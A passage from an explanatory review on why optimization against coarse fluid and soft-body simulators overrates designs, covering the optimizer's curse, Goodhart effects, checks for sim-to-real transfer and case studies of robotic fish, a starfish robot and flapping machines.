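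In PlasticineLab's task of moving three pieces of clay to three targets, the optimizer often crowded two or three pieces into the same target. This poor local solution came from the objective rather than the physics, because each particle's score depended on its nearest target. *Rethinking Optimization with Differentiable Simulation from a Global Perspective* (2022) found many such poor local solutions, as well as flat regions, in simulations of deformable objects, and combined gradients with a broader search. *FluidLab* (2023), whose tasks include latte art, ice cream and indoor air circulation, also reports very uneven scores that make gradients hard to use.

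SoftGym has ten tasks with cloth, rope and water. It avoids the difficulty of grasping by using a "picker", a small sphere that attaches to the nearest particle and carries it. A picker can take exactly one layer from a folded towel and never loses its grip. The picker was designed to separate planning from grasping, and SoftGym offers robot arms as an alternative. But a plan that depends on picking up one layer is likely to fail with a real gripper.

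Earlier, *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2018) tried to simulate the grasp. The gripper passed through the cloth when the collision margin was small, and pushed the cloth away before closing when the margin was large. The researchers fastened the cloth to the fingertips instead of relying on contact, and used several fastening points because a single one made the cloth spin unnaturally. Fixes like this during development may be one reason published exploits are so rare.

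In SoftZoo, the optimizer can choose a robot's shape, stiffness and muscles, and the ground may be covered in snow or sand. The optimizer is more likely to exploit simulation errors here than when it only plans movements for a fixed body, because it can choose limbs thinner than a grid cell or soft enough to tear, or a foot that benefits from sticking. None of these exploits has been documented.

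### Transfer to real cloth and dough

Early checks against real materials were small. Lin and colleagues repeated two sequences of pick-and-place movements with a real robot and cloth, and judged that the cloth behaved similarly to the simulated cloth, but they still expected learned policies to be difficult to transfer directly. In 2021, Huang and colleagues wrote that transfer from PlasticineLab to the real world was largely unexplored. *Learning Closed-loop Dough Manipulation Using a Differentiable Reset Module* (2022) reported that a policy trained using a differentiable simulator outperformed other methods on real dough and handled different sizes and shapes. The benchmarks described here provide no comparable success rates for real liquid.

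The evidence is now much stronger for cloth. *SimWeaver* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained robots entirely in simulation to fold and unfold garments, handle silk and put a snack into a plastic bag. It used 200 simulated demonstrations per task and fabric properties measured in the laboratory. The real robots succeeded in 105 of 115 trials (91%), with success rates ranging from 83% for unfolding a T-shirt to 100% for grasping silk.

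Before that, they had three simulators repeat the same two-armed lift of a garment:

| Simulator | Grasped the garment | Cloth and gripper overlapped | Simulation exploded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Sim, particle cloth | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Newton, vertex block descent | 100% | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| SimWeaver | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Hu and colleagues compared their own simulator with others at recommended settings, so expert tuning might narrow the difference. A search that scored only whether the gripper held the garment would have given Newton full marks, although every lift in Newton ended in a physically impossible state.

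SimWeaver also simplifies the physics by turning off collisions between layers of cloth near the gripper's jaws, because resolving them there makes the cloth jitter. The policies still transferred to the real world, probably in part because they imitated planned demonstrations instead of searching freely for a high score, which gave them little opportunity to exploit the missing collisions. Transfer also depended on varying the simulated images to match the quirks of the real cameras. Without this variation, real-world success fell to zero on all five tasks.

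A simulator can also help to choose between policies trained without it. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) fitted both the physics and the colours of a simulation to real scenes. Success rates in the simulation correlated with real success rates at above 0.9. However, the policies had learned by imitation and hadn't been optimized against this simulator. The correlation could be much weaker for policies that had, because optimization favours behaviour whose success the simulator overestimates.

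According to *DAPPT* (2026), the gap between simulated and real deformable objects and particles is still too large to bridge accurately. Its method therefore leaves these materials out of training and teaches a robot hand to move a simulated rigid tool along many different paths. After training, it uses a detailed simulation or the real material to find which configuration suits the task. This gives an optimizer far less room to exploit errors in simulated sand or dough, because it can only choose among tool movements that the hand has already learned.

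## Why search finds the errors of coarse fluid and soft-body models

Optimization favours overestimated behaviour even when the simulator is right on average. Suppose a program scores many designs, and each score equals the design's true performance plus an error that is positive as often as negative. The design with the highest score will usually be a good one, but its error will usually be positive, because positive errors raise scores. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for people who rank options by estimated value.

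In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets nothing. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but slowly. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates it by 0.54 on average. (That figure comes from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007); the original paper gave 0.22.)

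The effect doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a one-line proof. Let $t$ be true performance and $s$ the score, let $k$ be the design with the highest score and $m$ the design that is truly best. Then

$$t_k - s_k \;\le\; t_k - s_m \;\le\; t_m - s_m$$

The first step holds because $k$ has the highest score, and the second because $m$ is truly best. If the scores are right on average, the right-hand side averages zero, so the winner is on average no better than its score. If the scores sometimes pick the wrong design, the winner is on average worse than its score.

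Robot controllers trained in simulation have the same problem, which Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call simulation optimization bias. They average each controller's score over several simulators with randomly drawn parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients. They prove that the highest of these averages tends to exceed what even the best controller would average over all possible draws, and that adding simulators tends to shrink this bias. The proof treats the real world as one of the possible draws. That is reasonable for an unknown mass, but a stateless fluid model has no wake whatever its coefficients, so no draw can reproduce the wake of a real fluid.

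### The size of the overestimate

The overestimate is easy to calculate if true performance and error are independent and both follow normal distributions. Let true performance have a standard deviation of 1 and the error a standard deviation of $\sigma$, so that the scores have a variance of $1+\sigma^2$. The highest of $N$ scores lies on average $m_N$ standard deviations above the mean, and for 10,000 candidates $m_N$ is about 3.85. True performance makes up a share $\lambda = 1/(1+\sigma^2)$ of the variance, and on average the same share of any given score. The winner's expected score and true performance are therefore

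$$\text{score} = m_N\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{true performance} = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's score | Winner's true performance | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 6.9 |

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, writes the same overestimate as $\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\,m_N$, where $V$ is the variance of the error.

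With an error of 0.5, the search finds a design nearly as good as the best one available. With an error of 2, four-fifths of the winning score is error, and trying a million candidates instead of 10,000 raises the winner's score by 2.3 but its true performance by only 0.45.

A fluid model computes the same wrong force every time a design makes the same stroke, so repeating the trial doesn't average the error away. The only randomness is in which designs the search tries.

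Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which here means multiplying each score by $\lambda$. If all designs have equally large errors, this corrects the winner's score but the same design still wins. When the errors differ, the winner can change. A familiar stroke's score of 3, with a typical error of 0.5, shrinks to 2.4, while a strange stroke's score of 6, with a typical error of 2, shrinks to 1.2. A search that uses only raw scores picks the strange one. The correction requires knowing how large the error is, which is hardest for motions that nobody has measured.

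### Extreme errors and shared errors

Normally distributed errors are a fairly mild case. Suppose a numerical fault replaces the score of one design in a thousand with a huge random number. Among 10,000 designs, about ten will have the fault, and one of them will almost certainly get the top score. On average, that design will be no better than one picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If the error is independent of true performance and extreme errors are common enough, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields no gain in true performance. If extreme errors are rare enough, true performance keeps rising, provided it has no upper limit. They were studying rewards for language models, but both proofs apply to any score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that the score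 and the goal can become negatively correlated, and suggests feedback between an algorithm and its environment as one source of extreme errors. The moving particle cloud of Johnson and colleagues had such feedback, because its current pushed the swimmer and the swimmer's motion added to the current.

Similar designs also tend to have similar errors. An error that all designs share shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which design wins. Errors shared within groups of designs also mislead the search less than independent errors do. Suppose the 10,000 designs form 100 families of 100, and all members of a family have the same error, with a standard deviation of 2 across families. The search then samples only 100 different errors instead of 10,000. The winner scores about 7.6 and has a true value of about 2.7, compared with 8.6 and 1.7 when errors are independent.

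Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured this benefit while choosing among language-model settings and classifiers by test score. When all candidates answered the same questions, the winner's score was typically overstated by about a fifth as much as when each had its own, for the same total number of questions. (Part of the gain came from each candidate answering more questions.)

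All this assumes that the search draws designs at random, but evolution and gradient methods produce new designs close to the ones that already score well. Once they reach a family of designs with a favourable error, they keep exploring it. If the errors of similar designs were independent, a favourable error in one would not lead the search to others.

Errors can also depend on how good a design really is. For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that the true performance of top-scoring designs is proportional to their score, with the factor

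$$\frac{1+c}{1+\sigma^2+2c}$$

where $c$ is the covariance between error and true performance. Their proof covers errors with a smaller spread than true performance, for which the factor is always positive. The same formula holds for larger errors, and there it can turn negative. If $\sigma$ is 2 and the correlation falls below −0.5, the winner is worse than the average design. A fluid model would have to overrate bad designs and underrate good ones to do this, for example by giving stacked paddles too much thrust while leaving out the thrust that good swimmers get from wakes.

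### What is special about fluids and soft materials

Everything so far applies to any imperfect score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes this statistical effect from extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes candidates out of the range where the score was reliable. Coarse models of fluids and soft bodies have several properties that make this likely, though the case is stronger for some properties than for others.

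The most important error is that the medium doesn't move. The paddle from the earlier example, with an area of 0.01 square metres, gives the water 0.5 newton-seconds of momentum when it pushes through 10 centimetres at 1 metre per second. It sweeps through one litre of water. If that litre kept all the momentum, it would move backward at 0.5 metres per second, and a second push in the same place would have half the speed relative to the water and a quarter of the drag. The momentum actually spreads through more water, so the loss of drag is smaller, but a stateless model leaves it out entirely.

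Ignoring the water's motion matters much more when a creature hovers, starts from rest, or beats its limbs fast or close together than when it cruises, because a cruising creature keeps pushing against undisturbed water. A walking simulator also treats the ground as fixed, but this causes little error because a real floor hardly moves. The nearest equivalent for soft materials is PlasticineLab's one-way coupling.

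Fitted coefficients pose a different problem, because they can match the measured motions and still be wrong for those a search chooses. *Simple Models, Real Swimming* fitted its five coefficients to a robotic fish cruising at 0.60 and 1.19 tail beats per second. On eight further swims the average error in speed was only 0.019 metres per second, although it grew at higher frequencies. The fitted coefficient for slender drag was 7.79, about 31 times MuJoCo's default, which suggests that it compensates for effects missing from the formula. The researchers then trained a controller that could beat the tail up to five times a second and that learned to turn, speed up and slow down, none of which the fit covered. The controller reached 93% of its targets in simulation, but the researchers list turning and changes of speed as remaining challenges in matching the real robot.

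Matching the speed can hide large errors in the forces. In steady swimming, thrust balances drag. If thrust is $c_t w^2$, with $w$ the speed of the tail, and drag is $c_d U^2$, the swimmer's speed is

$$U = w\sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_d}}$$

Halving both coefficients leaves every cruising speed unchanged, but it halves the calculated power and doubles the distance the swimmer coasts after its tail stops. A search for low energy use would therefore rely on power values that are wrong by a factor of two, even though the model had passed its test on speed.

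Refitting the coefficients to the same measurements may not reveal the error. In simulations of policies for assigning people, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) re-evaluated optimized policies with models fitted to resampled versions of the original data. One type of model reproduced the whole overestimate, while another removed most of it. However, a controller that corrects its own course can still work with moderately wrong coefficients, as the simulated fruit fly showed.

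### Small errors that act all the time

A walking robot touches the ground only now and then, while a swimmer exchanges force with the water over its whole surface at every instant. *Simple Models, Real Swimming* draws the same contrast. For a good swimmer, a small bias in the force mostly doesn't add up over thousands of strokes, because drag limits the speed. If thrust is 2% too high in the formula above, the speed is 1% too high, however long the trial lasts.

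The bias matters far more when large forces should cancel. Suppose a paddle moves back and forth at 1 metre per second relative to the body, with quadratic drag, and the model makes its backward push 2% too strong. The body gains speed until the paddle's motion relative to the water evens out the two strokes, which happens at about

$$U \approx \frac{0.02}{4}\times 1\ \text{m/s} = 5\ \text{mm/s}$$

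If we ignore the body's own drag, which is negligible at this speed, the body drifts 20 centimetres in a 40-second trial when it should stay in place. That drift could be enough to win in the first generations, when most creatures barely move, though it would be a poor result late in a search. Evolution could then enlarge whatever produces the bias.

Smoothness helps a search to do this. Let $x$ be the change in one design parameter from its truly best value. Near that value, true performance falls as $-\tfrac12kx^2$, and a smooth error changes roughly as $gx$. The score is highest at $x = g/k$, where

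$$\text{loss in true performance} = \frac{g^2}{2k}, \qquad \text{gain in score} = \frac{g^2}{2k}$$

A small slope $g$ therefore does little harm in any one parameter. But if the parameters act independently, the losses add up. If each of 20 parameters reduces real performance by half a percent, the design gets 10% worse while its score rises by 10%. The search also moves furthest along parameters with a small $k$, which hardly affect real performance, so it can end up well outside the measured range.

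Evolution can climb the same slopes by small mutations, while a gradient method follows them directly. *Fast Aquatic Swimmer Optimization with Differentiable Projective Dynamics* (Nava, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) optimizes soft swimmers with gradients that pass through a neural network trained to predict the flow. Those gradients include the slope of the network's errors, and Lee and colleagues describe the network's accuracy on new shapes and flow conditions as generally poor. Many contact errors instead begin abruptly. For example, no gradient points toward a foot sinking through the floor between two time steps until it happens.

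The sum over parameters also explains why letting a search change body shape is risky. Every extra shape parameter adds another possible loss, and a new shape can make coefficients measured on the old one invalid. *Simple Models, Real Swimming* predicts that shape optimization will need a richer fluid model. The open-ended tubes that Corucci and colleagues evolved fit this argument, since evolution could remove the front of a mantle only because it controlled the body. But the argument rests on the mathematics and on separate cases, because none of the studies described here compared the errors from the same search run with and without control over shape.

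### What keeps the errors in check

A model that overstates energy losses is harder to exploit. Drag in still water can't supply energy, which rules out the most extreme errors as long as the numerical methods are sound.

However, a pessimistic model can avoid overestimating the winning design without changing which design wins. In the example with an error of 2, subtracting 5 from every score leaves the winner with 3.6, still well above its true 1.7. Subtracting 10 gives it −1.4, which is below its true score, but the same mediocre design still wins. The choice depends on how much the error varies between designs, and a drag formula can be pessimistic on average while its error still varies a great deal.

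Limiting the search directly addresses that variation. The escape turn that Lee and colleagues optimized worked on the real eel robot, even though gradients make smooth errors easy to exploit. Each of the seven numbers in the search had limits. For instance, the bending angles had to stay between 10 and 36 degrees. One ended up at exactly 36, so the search would probably have gone further without the limit. Imitating recorded motion has a similar effect, as with the fruit fly and the garment-folding robots. But neither approach can find a much better design outside the permitted range.

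A more detailed model does not necessarily have smaller errors. The particle fluid simulation in which the eel barely advanced also ran about ten times slower than the grid solver on the same processor. Even a flow solver accurate enough for aircraft can produce two solutions for the same airfoil. Extra detail is worth the added computation when it restores an effect whose absence a particular search could exploit, such as downwash for a hovering wing.

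### Fluids compared with rigid contact

The survey by Lehman and colleagues might suggest that contact models are a greater danger than fluid models. Besides the soft robots that sank into the ground, it describes creatures by Sims that knocked two corners of their bodies together and shot into the air, and video-game robots that evolved a wiggle for climbing vertical walls. In its only physics exploit involving swimming, some of Sims's early swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

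The cause was the method for advancing the simulation in time, not the drag formula. Sims first used Euler's method, which assumes that velocities and forces stay constant during each step. For a part that oscillates on a spring at $\omega$ radians per second, a step of length $\Delta t$ multiplies its energy by

$$1+(\omega\,\Delta t)^2$$

With steps of 0.01 seconds, an oscillation at 2 radians per second gains about 4% in energy over a second. At 20 radians per second, it gains 4% in every step, so its energy grows fiftyfold in a second. Sims's creatures had powered joints instead of springs, so these figures only illustrate why fast twitching helped them. The same error could have occurred on land.

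The survey contains no exploit of a drag formula, but this is weak evidence that such exploits are rare. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were interesting, and nobody knows how many fluid and contact experiments the stories were drawn from. They also explain that researchers tend to fix such faults and leave them out of their papers.

Contact probably produces more violent errors, but errors in fluid forces are more likely to go unnoticed. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly, which works well for a robot that walks up a wall. However, a swimmer with 20% too much thrust just looks like a good swimmer. Finding that error takes a flow solver or a water tank, and most of the studies that evolved swimmers used neither. Similarly, only a flow solver revealed the extra power that the optimized hawkmoth stroke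 needed.

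## Testing whether an optimized result works in the real medium

Flow solvers and water tanks both take time and money, so it makes sense to start with cheaper checks. Every check needs a baseline as well as the optimized design, for example the stroke the search started from. The share of the improvement that survives is

$$R=\frac{J_{\text{test}}(\text{winner})-J_{\text{test}}(\text{baseline})}{J_{\text{sim}}(\text{winner})-J_{\text{sim}}(\text{baseline})}$$

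where $J_{\text{sim}}$ is the score in the simulation used for the search and $J_{\text{test}}$ the score in the check. If $R$ is near 1, the improvement holds up. If it is negative, the search has made the design worse. An error that raises both scores equally cancels out, as it should.

### Four checks, from cheap to costly

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller time steps, grid cells or particles | False energy, missed collisions, false drag from a coarse grid | Physics missing from the equations |
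| Different coefficients | A result that needs one particular value | Effects that no coefficient represents |
| A different class of model | Dependence on still water or another simplification | Errors that both models share |
| A physical test | Any model error that matters under the tested conditions | Behaviour under other conditions |

The easiest check is to rerun the same motion with a finer calculation. Suppose a swimmer reaches 60 centimetres per second with the time step used in the search, 52 with half that step and 48 with a quarter. The change halves each time, so the speed is converging to about 44, and the search overstated it by 36%. If the changes don't shrink, the calculation isn't converging and none of the speeds is reliable.

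In three dimensions, halving both the cell width and the time step takes 16 times as much computation, which is practical for one motion. Refinement can't correct a stateless model, because its results converge to an answer without a wake. An optimized airfoil needs the Mach sweep described earlier as well as refinement.

Varying the coefficients also takes little computation, but the range matters. If the thrust and drag coefficients can each be off by 20%, a cruising swimmer's speed can be anywhere from 18% lower to 22% higher. The real uncertainty may be far larger. *Simple Models, Real Swimming* fitted a slender-drag coefficient of 7.79 to its robotic fish. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, used the same MuJoCo formulas for another tendon-driven fish and got 0.045 for the head and body, 0.551 for the tail and 0.004 for the fin. The values needn't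 agree, because the two fish have different shapes and the second fit treats the three zones separately. But they differ by a factor of at least 14, which suggests that these coefficients are not properties of water that can be looked up and varied by a few percent.

A better approach is to collect many sets of coefficients that match the measurements about equally well and run both the winner and the baseline with each. Masses and inertias should come from the actual design. Early in their fitting, Maloney and colleagues found that some combinations of mass distribution and fluid coefficients made the simulated fish swim backward when it used a forward gait.

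An optimized result should be retested in a different class of model, not just a different program. Two simulators that use the same stateless formulas will give similar results for a hovering wing, and both will leave out the downwash. The second model should include any effect whose absence the winner might be exploiting, such as the movement of the water around a limb that beats rapidly in one place.

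It helps to run the optimized result twice, once replaying its recorded movements and once with its controller active. The replay tests the forces. An active controller may mask a force error by using more power, so its power use needs checking too. If the two models disagree, the slower one isn't necessarily right, as shown by the eel that barely advanced in a particle fluid.

Physical tests can also mislead, because hardware wears during testing. In *Toward Evolved Flight*, Hunt, Hornby and Lohn ran a flapping-wing aircraft on a rotating arm over several weeks. Its gears, linkages and hinges wore loose, and its top speed fell from about 20 feet per second to 17. If they had tested a baseline setting at the start and an optimized one at the end, the optimized setting would have had to be about 18% faster just to match the baseline's measured speed. Alternating the two settings within one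 session avoids this problem.

### Why typical motions are a poor test

A model can pass a test on ordinary motions and still fail on the motion a search selects. Even without a search, elongated body theory fitted to one set of motions predicted another set poorly. *Simple Models, Real Swimming* fitted the theory to two swims and used it to predict the speeds of eight others, with an average error of 0.134 metres per second. Refitting the theory to those eight swims reduced the error to 0.027 metres per second.

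Simulated forces can also be wrong when the motion looks right. In *Sim2Real for Soft Robotic Fish via Differentiable Simulation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) simulated three air-powered silicone fish tails, each about 10 centimetres long. They adjusted the stiffness of the simulated materials until the tails bent correctly under constant pressure. When the tails flapped, the simulation still predicted their positions to within 3% of their length.

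For thrust, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on readings from a force sensor that held the tail in place. With the stiffer silicone, they trained it on flapping at 1, 2 and 3 beats a second and tested it at 4, where it predicted nearly twice the measured force. They attributed the error to limited training data. An optimizer searching for thrust with this network could easily have settled on the faster beat because of that error.

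Testing a few runners-up is also useful. If the third-best design in simulation beats the first in water, the designer learns that the model misranked them and gets a better design.

### A worked decision with a starfish robot

*Underwater Soft Robot Modeling and Control with Differentiable Simulation* (Du, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) reports the simulated and measured speeds for every round of an optimization. The robot is a four-legged starfish made of silicone foam. Tendons pull all four legs inward together, and rails through the body keep it swimming straight. The simulation computes thrust and drag on each surface triangle from that triangle's velocity and angle. Ten adjustable numbers set the stiffness of the foam and tendons and the shape of the two force curves.

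In each round, Du and colleagues fitted these numbers to the robot's latest recorded swim and then used gradients to find a faster stroke. They repeated this three-second stroke ten times on the robot. The simulated speeds below are predictions for strokes that the model had not yet been fitted to:

| Stroke | Simulated speed (cm/s) | Measured speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Handmade | 0.01 | 0.21 |
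| Optimized, round 1 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Round 2 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Round 3 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Round 4 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Round 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Suppose the robot has to reach 0.6 centimetres per second. After round 1, the new stroke was 20% too slow in the tank, although the simulation had predicted that it would exceed the required speed by 38%. The usual check on the model would also have been reassuring, because fitting had reduced the mismatch with the handmade stroke by about two-thirds, to the lowest value in the study.

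The stroke was an improvement, but its score was far too high. If the fitted model reproduced the handmade stroke's real speed of 0.21, then $R$ is 0.27/0.62, or 0.44. It makes sense to reject the stroke for use, but still fit the model to its recording and search again. Round 2 also passes in simulation and fails in the tank. Round 3 passes in both, and by the end the robot swims 3.6 times as fast as with the handmade stroke.

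Someone who simply chose the highest simulated speed would have picked the slowest of the five optimized strokes. (Each round used a different fit, so the five scores don't form a single ranking.)

Du and colleagues also ran the robot in an empty tank, where it barely moved. They needed this control because the robot was on rails and might have moved forward by rubbing against them.

Redesigning the legs based on the final model would still be risky. Its fitted drag curve gives zero drag for surfaces moving edge-on, which can't be right for foam in water, and its simulated water never moves. The fit works for strokes close to those the robot has already performed.

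### Evolved fins and trained fish

Simulations can also underrate a design. In *Evolutionary Design and Experimental Validation of a Flexible Caudal Fin* (2012), Clark, Moore and colleagues evolved the stiffness of an 8-centimetre-long rectangular tail fin for a small robotic fish. Their simulator modelled the fin as three rigid segments joined by springs and calculated the forces using elongated body theory. They also printed six fins of different stiffness and timed the robot with each.

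The fastest printed fin reached 3.7 centimetres per second, while the best simulated one reached about 1.4. (The paper calls the measured speed nearly twice the simulated one, but these figures give a ratio of 2.6.) The underlying mathematical model, which ignores the fin's mass and holds the body still, predicted 5.1. In all three cases, a fin of medium stiffness was fastest. The best stiffness found by the search was 1.9 gigapascals, but the test couldn't confirm that value because the manufacturer gives only a range for each printed material, such as 2 to 3 gigapascals for the stiffest.

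Later work tested fins that evolution had selected. *Balancing performance and efficiency in a robotic fish with evolutionary multiobjective optimization* (Clark, Wang and colleagues, 2014) reports that speed and power efficiency in a large tank corresponded "reasonably well" to the simulation. *Evolutionary multiobjective design of a flexible caudal fin for robotic fish* (Clark, Tan and McKinley, 2015) also confirmed that several evolved fins balanced speed against power use. These results are good evidence that the method produces useful fins, but they don't show that the simulation is reliable at its extremes.

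Trained controllers can fail in more ways, and fewer of them have been tested in water. *Marinarium* (2026), which describes a test facility for underwater robots, reports that many reinforcement-learning studies stay in simulation or use real hardware only under very limited conditions. *FinsSim* (2026) reports that controllers transferred reliably from simulation to real underwater robots after the simulated thrusters and water forces had been calibrated.

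Maloney and colleagues' robotic fish, which has a single motor and a flexible tail, is the most informative case because they trained its controller entirely in a stateless model. During training, they varied the fluid coefficients by 20% and the tail's stiffness by 15%, and they moved on to harder targets only when the simulated fish reached more than 95% of the current ones. In an outdoor pool, the physical robot came within 5 centimetres of 11 out of 22 fixed targets, and within 20 centimetres of 13. It also came within 20 centimetres of 7 out of 8 targets after a prod, a bad start or a swim through stirred water. It missed all four targets that lay to the side and slightly behind, because it couldn't turn tightly enough. The researchers placed the targets by hand, so these counts are not a general success rate.

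They also found a likely exploit. In their simplified account, the fluid model has the same weakness as the flapping-wing formulas, in that it gives a small, fast flutter as much thrust as a large, slow stroke. When a controller could command the motor directly, it learned to flutter. Only 44% of the power in its tail velocity was below 4 beats a second, compared with 92% in the swims used for fitting.

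The controller tested in the pool could not do this. It chose the amplitude, frequency and offset of a smooth rhythm with a fixed upper limit on frequency. In simulation, this kept 97% of the power in the fitted band. Maloney and colleagues conclude that transfer depended on this limit rather than on an accurate fluid model. That is plausible, but they never ran the fluttering controller on the fish, so the flutter might work in water. They also trained the two controllers with different fluid fits and motor models.

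### Flapping robots

There is less evidence for evolved flapping machines. In *Evolving Buildable Flapping Ornithopters*, Van Breugel and Lipson evolved wing motions together with mechanisms that could produce them, ultimately aiming to build a machine that flies freely. Lipson's Creative Machines Lab built a 24-gram hovering machine that claps its wings together and flings them apart. The machine's description attributes its flight to this effect and the bending of the wings, and doesn't mention evolution, so it isn't evidence that an evolved stroke transferred to real air.

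In *Towards Practical Autonomous Flight Simulation for Flapping Wing Biomimetic Robots*, Qian, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested a quasi-steady simulator that omits wake capture but includes the average flow from the wings over the tail. They tuned a controller in simulation, used the same settings on a real flapping robot, and got similar results. As with the simulated fruit fly, this is better evidence that the model is useful for steering a given machine than for choosing a new wingbeat.

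In *Hovering Flight of Soft-Actuated Insect-Scale Micro Aerial Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hsiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a controller in simulation and then used it to fly a real robot the size of an insect. The controller kept the robot in the air for up to 50 seconds, with an average sideways error of 1.34 centimetres. One of their robots weighs 720 milligrams and has eight wings. They varied its mass, inertia, delays and the pull of its power wires during training.

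The simulation contains no wing aerodynamics. The controller commands an average thrust and two turning forces, and the robot's existing drive system produces them. The controller therefore can't exploit an error in the lift formula, and the flight doesn't test whether an optimized wing stroke would transfer to the real robot.

### Searching on a real machine

A search that tests every candidate in real air or water avoids errors from fluid models, but it doesn't fix a loosely specified objective. *Creation of a Learning, Flying Robot by Means of Evolution* (Augustsson, Wolff and Nordin, 2002) describes a winged robot that learned to flap without any model of flight. In *Winged robot learns to fly* (2002), Sample reports that the robot exploited the objective early on by standing on its wing tips, but abandoned this after three hours. A more accurate aerodynamic model would not have prevented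 the exploit, because standing raises the body without any help from the air.

Hunt and colleagues' flapping aircraft had the same problem. In the first runs, the evolutionary search set the motor speed and tail position to maximize forward speed and ignored lift. The aircraft needs about 22 feet per second to stay up, and on the arm it never got much beyond 20. The arm added drag and held the aircraft up whenever its wings didn't, so a setting could score best even if the aircraft couldn't fly with it. The researchers planned to require enough lift in the next phase. *All in a Flap* describes a search on a flapping plate in water. It selected only for high average lift, so the strokes could waste energy.

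### Putting the gap into the search

A search can take likely errors into account from the start, instead of leaving all testing to the end. Nick Jakobi's minimal simulations, developed in the 1990s, have two parts. One contains the few features that the behaviour needs and that the designer can model reliably. The other contains everything else, which varies randomly from trial to trial so that a controller can't succeed by relying on it. The reliable part also varies slightly, to cover its own errors. Jakobi used this approach to evolve controllers for wheeled and legged robots.

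Randomizing the simulation works less well for swimming. A designer could add random pushes to stand in for an unknown wake, so that the winning swimmer wouldn't depend on still water. But thrust comes from the same fluid forces that the designer can't model reliably. No stroke works if all of those forces vary wildly, and small variations leave most of the simulation's error in place. Random pushes would also prevent a swimmer from learning to use the vortices of another swimmer ahead of it.

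Randomizing the coefficients is a milder version of this idea. Du and colleagues say it handles modelling errors by training a robust but conservative controller, while their own method tries to reduce the errors directly. The two methods can be combined, since refitting the coefficients narrows the range over which they have to vary.

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, in *The Transferability Approach* (2013), run a small number of real tests during the search. They measure how far each tested behaviour differs between simulation and reality, and interpolate to estimate the difference for untested behaviours. They then search for designs with both a high simulated score and a small estimated difference. In the starfish example, one stroke scored 0.83 but was off by 0.35, and another scored 0.66 and was off by 0.01. This method would keep both as possible compromises for the designer to choose between.

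Penalizing any difference between simulated and real performance works only near behaviours that someone has tested. It can also reject designs that perform better in reality than in simulation. Clark and colleagues' printed fin swam 2.6 times as fast as the simulation predicted, and the penalty would count against it.

Multi-fidelity optimization combines a cheap model with a smaller number of expensive results, from a flow solver or an experiment. A simple form corrects the cheap score:

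$$\hat J(x)=J_{\text{cheap}}(x)+\delta(x)$$

The term $\delta$ is a smooth function fitted to the differences at designs that have results from both. Because the correction is reliable only near those designs, the search stays within a set distance of them. After each test, the search uses $R$ to compare the actual improvement with the predicted one. A common rule shortens the distance if $R$ is below 0.25 and lengthens it if $R$ is above 0.75. The first starfish stroke had an $R$ of 0.44, so this rule would leave the distance unchanged.

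Even when a controller first learns in a fast surrogate, the slower simulation can still take up most of the training time. *Simple Models, Real Swimming* describes an earlier project in which a robotic fish's controller trained in a surrogate for under an hour, then needed 16 more days of training in a two-dimensional flow solver.

### What a proof against a fluid model establishes

A test covers a limited number of cases, and a mathematical proof that a controller is safe might cover more. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes such proofs for AI systems in general. They require a model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets that statement in the model. A proof about a swimming robot would therefore depend on how the model represents the fluid.

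Suppose a robot has to stay near a fixed point, and its controller pulls it back like a damped spring. If $x$ is its distance from the point,

$$\ddot x=-k\,x-c\,\dot x+d(t), \qquad |d(t)|\le\varepsilon$$

where $k$ and $c$ set the strength of the pull and the damping, and $d$ is the acceleration that the fluid model gets wrong. If the robot starts at rest at the point and the damping is strong enough to prevent oscillation ($c^2\ge4k$), one can prove that it never strays further than $\varepsilon/k$. With $k=0.5$ per second squared and an error of at most 0.05 metres per second squared, it stays within 10 centimetres. If the error can reach 0.2, the true limit is 40 centimetres. The proof contains no mistake in either case, but the first number is wrong.

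The value of $\varepsilon$ therefore has to hold for the motions the controller will produce, so measuring it during gentle cruising isn't enough if the controller then makes sharp turns. De Boer and Buchner's reversing plate showed how suddenly an accurate formula can go wrong. The error also depends on the water's recent history, so the same pose and speed can give different values of $d$.

One approach is to define a limited set of motions, then prove that the model's error stays below $\varepsilon$ throughout the set and that no error of that size can push the robot out of it. The proof then needs no assumption about motions outside the set.

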